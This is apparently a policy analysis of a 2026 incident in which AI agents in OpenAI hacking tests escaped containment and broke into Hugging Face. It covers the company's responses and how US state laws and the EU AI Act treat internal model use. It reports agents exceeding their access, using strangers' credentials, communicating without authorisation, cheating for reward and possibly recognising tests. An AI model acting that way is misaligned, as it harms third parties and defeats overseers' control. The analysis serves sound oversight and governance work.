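OpenAI had already rated Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. METR (2026) had published an outside evaluation of Sol on 26 June, for which OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. The prototype was at an earlier stage, and OpenAI was still measuring its hacking ability when the attack happened. The attack came from that test and could have happened even if no employee had ever used the model. But it is not a pure case of harm before internal use, because a few staff were already using the prototype for research.

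### Warnings during training

Two incidents in May show more clearly that research runs can affect outsiders long before a release. On 13 May, an agent in a training run found a stranger's Hugging Face credential exposed online and used it to look for a file. On 26 May, agents in another research workload found six such credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the second incident is connected to the July break-in.

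Training also seems to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. In another case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward for the correct answer, which reinforced the cheating.

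Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common throughout one training run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply. A company that tested two checkpoints and counted only unauthorised messages could have concluded that nothing had changed.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline, added protections and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

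Meta had a similar problem. In August, it disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Outside testing is valuable, but it adds another place where containment can fail.

### Why some judgement has to come before the test

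A company usually finds out how dangerous a model is by testing it, so it has to decide how tightly to contain the model during those tests before it has the results. The most revealing tests can also be the riskiest, because testers reduce the model's refusals, give it hard tasks and let it reason for a long time to measure the upper limit of its ability. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may also not have completed their safety training.

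OpenAI's findings about July show how these conditions add to the danger. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised communication. Task difficulty also mattered. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing any impossible tasks might have made the test safer without making it less informative.

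The chance of seeing a serious break-out also depends on the number of runs. Suppose that one run in 10,000 leads to one, and that testers give a model 12 attempts at each of the 898 tasks. Over those 10,776 runs, the chance of at least one serious break-out is about 66%.

Even a well-contained test can produce dangerous information. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recently disclosed software flaws, the model found and used two that nobody had known about. OpenAI then had to report them to the software's maintainers.

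A company can first roughly estimate the new model's abilities from the previous model's results and the planned training. It can then contain the new model as if it had the most dangerous ability that the company can't rule out. This applies a safety buffer to the test environment. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also assessed whether incremental further development could pose certain risks. It considered this a first step, and wrote that developers would ideally do this themselves, before or during training, because they know their own training plans.

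Developers can then test the model in a setting where its mistakes harm nobody. After the July attack, OpenAI put the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and gave the models opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the original setting, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but in Apollo's samples Astra often showed awareness of being tested, so it may have recognised these tests too.

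Testers can also keep the safeguards that don't interfere with the measurement. A filter that blocks hacking requests would spoil a test of hacking ability, but testers could still use a monitor that only looks for attacks on outside systems. OpenAI left its production safeguards off in July and later found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked.

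Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Under the rules it announced in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued while its significance was still unclear. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the models it covers.

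### The Critical rule and Astra

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. It also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is a weak condition, because a company can do it before building or testing them.

News reports described the rule differently. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a commitment to pause so that OpenAI could work out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, which is less strict than a pause but lasts longer.

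OpenAI first applied the rule to Astra. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the preliminary finding a day after the company reached it.

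| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Possibly Critical | Internal activities involving Astra paused if they did not meet the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning announced; largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Possibly Critical | Large run restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
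| 3 September | Critical | Astra released |

It is unclear whether OpenAI was applying the Critical rule when it paused training for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training infrastructure, but it didn't say when the pause began. If the pause began when OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, it ended before the preliminary finding about Astra. But in August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

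OpenAI never fully halted work on Astra after 7 August, and activities that met the new requirements could continue. This is consistent with the rule if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then. It listed several that day, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. But on 18 August it said it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and it did not say when they met the Critical standard. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule ever required a complete halt.

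The evidence for the final designation was much stronger than a single benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on that version. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not say which checkpoint produced these results.

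OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, but there is a good argument that the July prototype had already crossed the threshold. The company wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents had worked out the attack themselves, without being told to target Hugging Face, which closely resembles the second condition for Critical.

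In August, OpenAI said it had evaluated earlier models, including Sol, and rated them High. This answers the objection for Sol, but OpenAI did not mention a rating for the prototype, which had done most of the damage. OpenAI could argue that the agents relied partly on exposed credentials and that one company is not "many" hardened systems. But "many" appears only in the first condition, and meeting either condition is enough.

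By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype, so a Critical rating after that date would have changed little. A Critical rating before the test would have required safeguards.

The connection between Astra and the July events also depends on what counts as the same model. On 19 July, agents based on another internal model broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That model belonged to Astra's family, but OpenAI considered it distinct because it had different post-training. With o1, OpenAI had applied earlier results to a version with further post-training, partly because the base model was the same. Both judgements may be right if the training differed greatly between Astra and the July model and only slightly between the o1 versions, but OpenAI did not publish a measurement of either difference.

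### Safety documents for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a check that would come before internal use and, in many cases, before the full set of capability tests. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that is hard to foresee.

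*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, is the fullest news account and describes three technical parts of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The first is preventing bad behaviour from forming, for example by finding and fixing training tasks that a model can solve by cheating. The second is containment, including regular attempts to break it and tamper-proof records of what agents do. The third is monitoring that can catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically.

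A colleague outside the group that wrote the documents then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case next, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check them.

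An individual veto is a stronger check than the April 2025 framework, which lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the veto helps only if a reviewer recognises the problem. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the agents' communication mattered.

卜 presents the guidelines as requirements, whereas OpenAI mostly writes about what "should" happen. OpenAI describes them as initial guidelines and is still working on a framework to codify them. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that the company has begun applying them and expects to change them. 杨 also reports that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest model earlier the same day.

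Under the proposal, a document approved before a training run has to cover checkpoints that don't exist yet. In one of the runs behind the July prototype, misbehaviour grew worse as training continued, so a document that was accurate at the start could have become outdated before the run ended. OpenAI's guidelines partly allow for this by calling for a pause in all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. A sharp rise in misbehaviour should count as such a problem.

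A rule tied to training runs would also cover the July attack only indirectly, because the attack happened during a test. The documents might still have helped by forcing someone to explain the warning signs from May before training continued.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's proposal relies mainly on its own staff to find weaknesses in the case for a run. Embedded assessments, which Anthropic has also begun to host, would let outsiders examine this stage by giving them access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer such assessments, but the argument fits the facts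 well. METR received Sol's final checkpoint, but the prototype was never meant for release, so it might never have reached an outside pre-release test.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

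An early, limited investigation of this kind followed the July attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent its chief scientist to work with two METR staff members at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, which an outsider would most need to examine to learn how the behaviour developed.

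In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's pilot has the clearest connection with training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them or their successors, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

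Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published more detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December. They can examine at least one internal-only model, read models' raw reasoning, and review selected alignment tests, records of past training runs and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

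Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

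A six-week visit would also have been too short to cover both the early warnings and the attack that summer, though it could have covered either one. More than nine weeks passed between the first suspicious training run that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, and the end of the attack on 13 July.

The limits on publication could matter even more. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other confidential information. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so it would learn if Transluce discovered another model like the July prototype, but Transluce could not publish that finding.

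## Whether the law makes internal use a trigger

OpenAI chose to admit Transluce and the other evaluators. As of December 2026, no law clearly requires a company to run a particular dangerous-capability test on a particular version of a model before its own staff use it. California requires large developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may require more, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model used only inside the company.

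### California's duty to have a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The company must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a model, so a model that only staff use doesn't trigger this report.

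Other provisions do cover internal use. The company must publish a safety framework that covers "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of the "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The company must also summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

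None of these provisions orders a specific test. They require the company to describe its approach and then to follow it. If a framework promises a full set of hacking tests on the latest checkpoint before more than 100 employees use a model, a company that skips those tests breaks the law. But if the framework promises only that a committee will consider the available evidence, the company can comply without testing anything new. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan.

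The duty to send summaries has a similar weakness. If it is read literally, a company that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. A company that never assessed its internal use could hardly claim to be following a framework on the subject, but the law doesn't specify how often it must assess that use or which checkpoint it must test.

"Extensively" is as vague as OpenAI's "large-scale". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". It could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how heavily the company relies on the model's work.

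Three months can also be longer than the period in which a frontier model is used only internally. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, so the whole period of purely internal use could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports METR's finding that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

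SB 53 comes closest to addressing versions where it requires the framework to explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need new disclosures, but those disclosures are for deployment. For internal use, Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report.

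A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may help. A company that told the state it had assessed its internal model, when it had tested only a much weaker checkpoint, might break this rule unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The company still wouldn't have to test the stronger version, but it would have a reason to say clearly which version it had tested.

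The law may also exclude some powerful models. A model whose training took 10²⁶ operations or fewer, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Using such a model internally creates none of these duties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on internal use almost exactly. Companies must explain how they handle "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models and how they review assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

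New York's law is stricter in a few ways. Companies must describe their approach "in detail", and a company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The new office can write further rules on reporting, so it could in principle require companies to identify the version they assessed.

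A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, even if the model is internal. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The act requires a company's framework to describe how the company governs internal use of its models, according to the news site MeriTalk. MeriTalk reports that this duty starts in January 2027, but two law firm publications, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, give January 2028.

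Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has met its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An audit could therefore expose a company that skipped a test it had promised to run before internal use, but a company that promised no such test would pass.

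### Two readings of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a working tool, such as a coding assistant, and usually contains a model plus an interface and other software. The Act applies to a system once its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, the Act mentions only placing it on the market. This matters because the duty to assess systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, is in the rules for models.

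Pistillo, a co-author of Apollo Research's paper on internal deployment, argues that the Act could still apply to a model that only staff use. A company nearly always builds such a model into a system, because staff need tools and access to use it for real work. When staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model built into its provider's own system then counts as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would therefore apply, including the duty to assess systemic risk if the model is powerful enough. Guidelines from the European Commission support this reading, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

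The narrower reading relies on the Act's main text, which doesn't mention putting models into service, though it easily could have. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself contains an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote, but it is probably the best argument against covering internal models.

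Whether the exception applies depends on what the model does. An agent that writes the code for a company's chatbot is arguably essential to that product, while one that summarises staff meetings probably isn't. An agent that helps design the next model is harder to classify, because the product doesn't exist yet. Both readings rely on a recital, which can help courts interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

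The Act has a separate exemption for models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company could try to describe nearly all its internal use this way. Pistillo argues against this by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product research. On this reading, training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be exempt, but using a model to build the next commercial one would not. Kwon and Casper make the same distinction.

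The comparison isn't binding, however, and another EU law supports a wider exemption. Under the data protection regulation, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded research. If a court followed that approach, much more of an AI company's work might qualify, though the word "sole" would still exclude a model that staff also use for ordinary business.

A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo concludes that work before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, but internal deployment can bring a system under it. On this view, a researcher could sample answers from a new checkpoint without triggering the Act, but a pilot among engineers in Dublin might trigger it.

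The dispute matters most for models that never reach customers. If a company releases a model, its duty to assess systemic risk covers the whole lifecycle, including development before release. So on the narrow reading, the same three months of internal use could fall under the Act or outside it, depending on whether the company later sells the model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code applies only to models the Act already covers, so signing it doesn't settle the dispute about internal use. For covered models, it comes closer than the American laws to requiring tests at particular times.

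Signatories to the Code promise to assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk.

According to Kwon and Casper, evaluations are due when a model crosses preset thresholds in training computation, in the computation it uses to answer, or in its affordances (the tools and access it has). Suppose a company sets a threshold at every doubling of training computation and another when a model gains access to production code. If it gives an existing checkpoint that access, it has to run an evaluation even though the parameters haven't changed. The training-based schedules that companies adopted in 2023 and 2024 would not have required one.

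A signatory must also update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, a condition that OpenAI's May 2026 framework repeats. The signatory itself judges whether it has such grounds.

The detailed report, which contains the evaluation results, is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that if an internal model doesn't count as on the market, regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a high-level description of the company's procedures. Regulators could then learn of an incident without having known what the model could do.

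### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission may soon have to take a position on some of these questions. Its AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient.

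The requests concern the July attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission also wants to know whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU, according to 界面's *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

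*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's case is hard for the Commission because most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI was still testing and never meant to sell. OpenAI could invoke the exemption for testing, and the Commission could reply that a few staff were already using the prototype for research. A ruling on that point would help settle when internal use begins under the Act. But the Commission could avoid the issue by basing its case on duties that apply to models the companies already sell.

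### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. From 1 February to 30 April 2027, 2,000 employees in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use it as a coding agent. The company fine-tunes the model every week on its own code, then retires the model without releasing it.

In California, use by 2,000 people very probably counts as extensive, so the company must carry out whatever review its framework promises for the decision to allow such use. If it sent its last quarterly summary on 31 January, the next is due on 30 April, the model's last day. That summary could be based entirely on tests of the January checkpoint, although the company has since fine-tuned the model about twelve times.

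New York's rules lead to much the same result, except that the company also needs a current disclosure statement. Illinois's framework duty has not yet begun. If the same events took place in 2028 and the Illinois law covered the company, an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own plan, though perhaps only after it had retired the model.

In the EU, the result depends on which of the two disputed readings is right. On the broad reading, the company put a system into service when its Dublin staff began using the agent, and the model counts as placed on the market from then on. If the model poses systemic risk, the company has to assess it, and the weekly fine-tuning may require further evaluations. On the narrow reading, the company may not have to assess the model.

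| Law | Before staff start using the model | During the three months | Version to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whatever review the framework promises | One summary of any risk assessment | Not specified |
| New York | The same, with a disclosure statement on file | One summary, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Not specified |
| Illinois | No framework duty until 2028 | No framework duty until 2028 | Not specified |
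| EU, broad reading, for a signatory of the Code | Assessment that finds the systemic risks acceptable | Evaluations at trigger points, and an updated report after a material change | Depends on the trigger points |
| EU, narrow reading | None | None | None |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have little practical effect on a model used only internally. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper add that officials can't request material about a model they don't know exists.

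### Proposals for disclosure, and their costs

Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could base the trigger on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. The example model would then be covered from its first day of real coding. They concede that regulators could not easily verify what the company says about that use. A limit on the total computation a model may use before an assessment would be easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that staff rarely use and catch a harmless one they use constantly.

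Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose reports that could satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules at once. A company would report on an internal model if the model posed more risk than anything the company had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a new training method that made misalignment harder to rule out. The company would argue in the report that the model, or an employee misusing it, lacked the means, motive or opportunity to cause serious harm.

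If a change undermined that argument, the company would have 14 days to send an update. It would also report every three months, in case many small changes added up to a large one. This would handle the weekly fine-tuning in the example much better than quarterly summaries alone, though staff might still use a riskier version for two weeks before the regulator received the update. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defences against its own staff could help a malicious insider, so they would put those details in a separate confidential annex for regulators.

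Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what such reports could contain. They would start with how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards apply, which behaviours the company monitors, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews. They propose a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Their list includes benchmark scores but not the checkpoint that produced each score, which would be useful and easy to add.

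Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosures could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and that news that a company had shifted computing power to internal research could lead its rivals to do the same. They think companies can avoid most of this harm by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. But confidentiality doesn't help a company whose practices would alarm the regulator, and the prospect of disclosure might discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

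Companies could also rush the reports if they had to write them often. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse how much staff time their proposal would take, though they expect most of the work to go into setting up the first report. They also accept that outsiders can't easily check a report without access to the models. METR had such access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.
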